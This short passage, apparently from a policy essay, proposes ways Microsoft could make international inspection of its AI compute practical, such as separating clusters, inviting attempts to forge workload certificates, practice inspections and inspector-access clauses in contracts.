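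Microsoft could also make inspection more practical. It could keep its largest AI clusters in separate buildings from its government work, and let outside researchers try to forge workload certificates on some of its machines. It could invite officials from a friendly country to a practice inspection, as Britain has done with the OPCW to prepare for a challenge inspection. It would need the US government's permission for anything sensitive. Its contracts with the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model could also state what an international inspector would be allowed to see.
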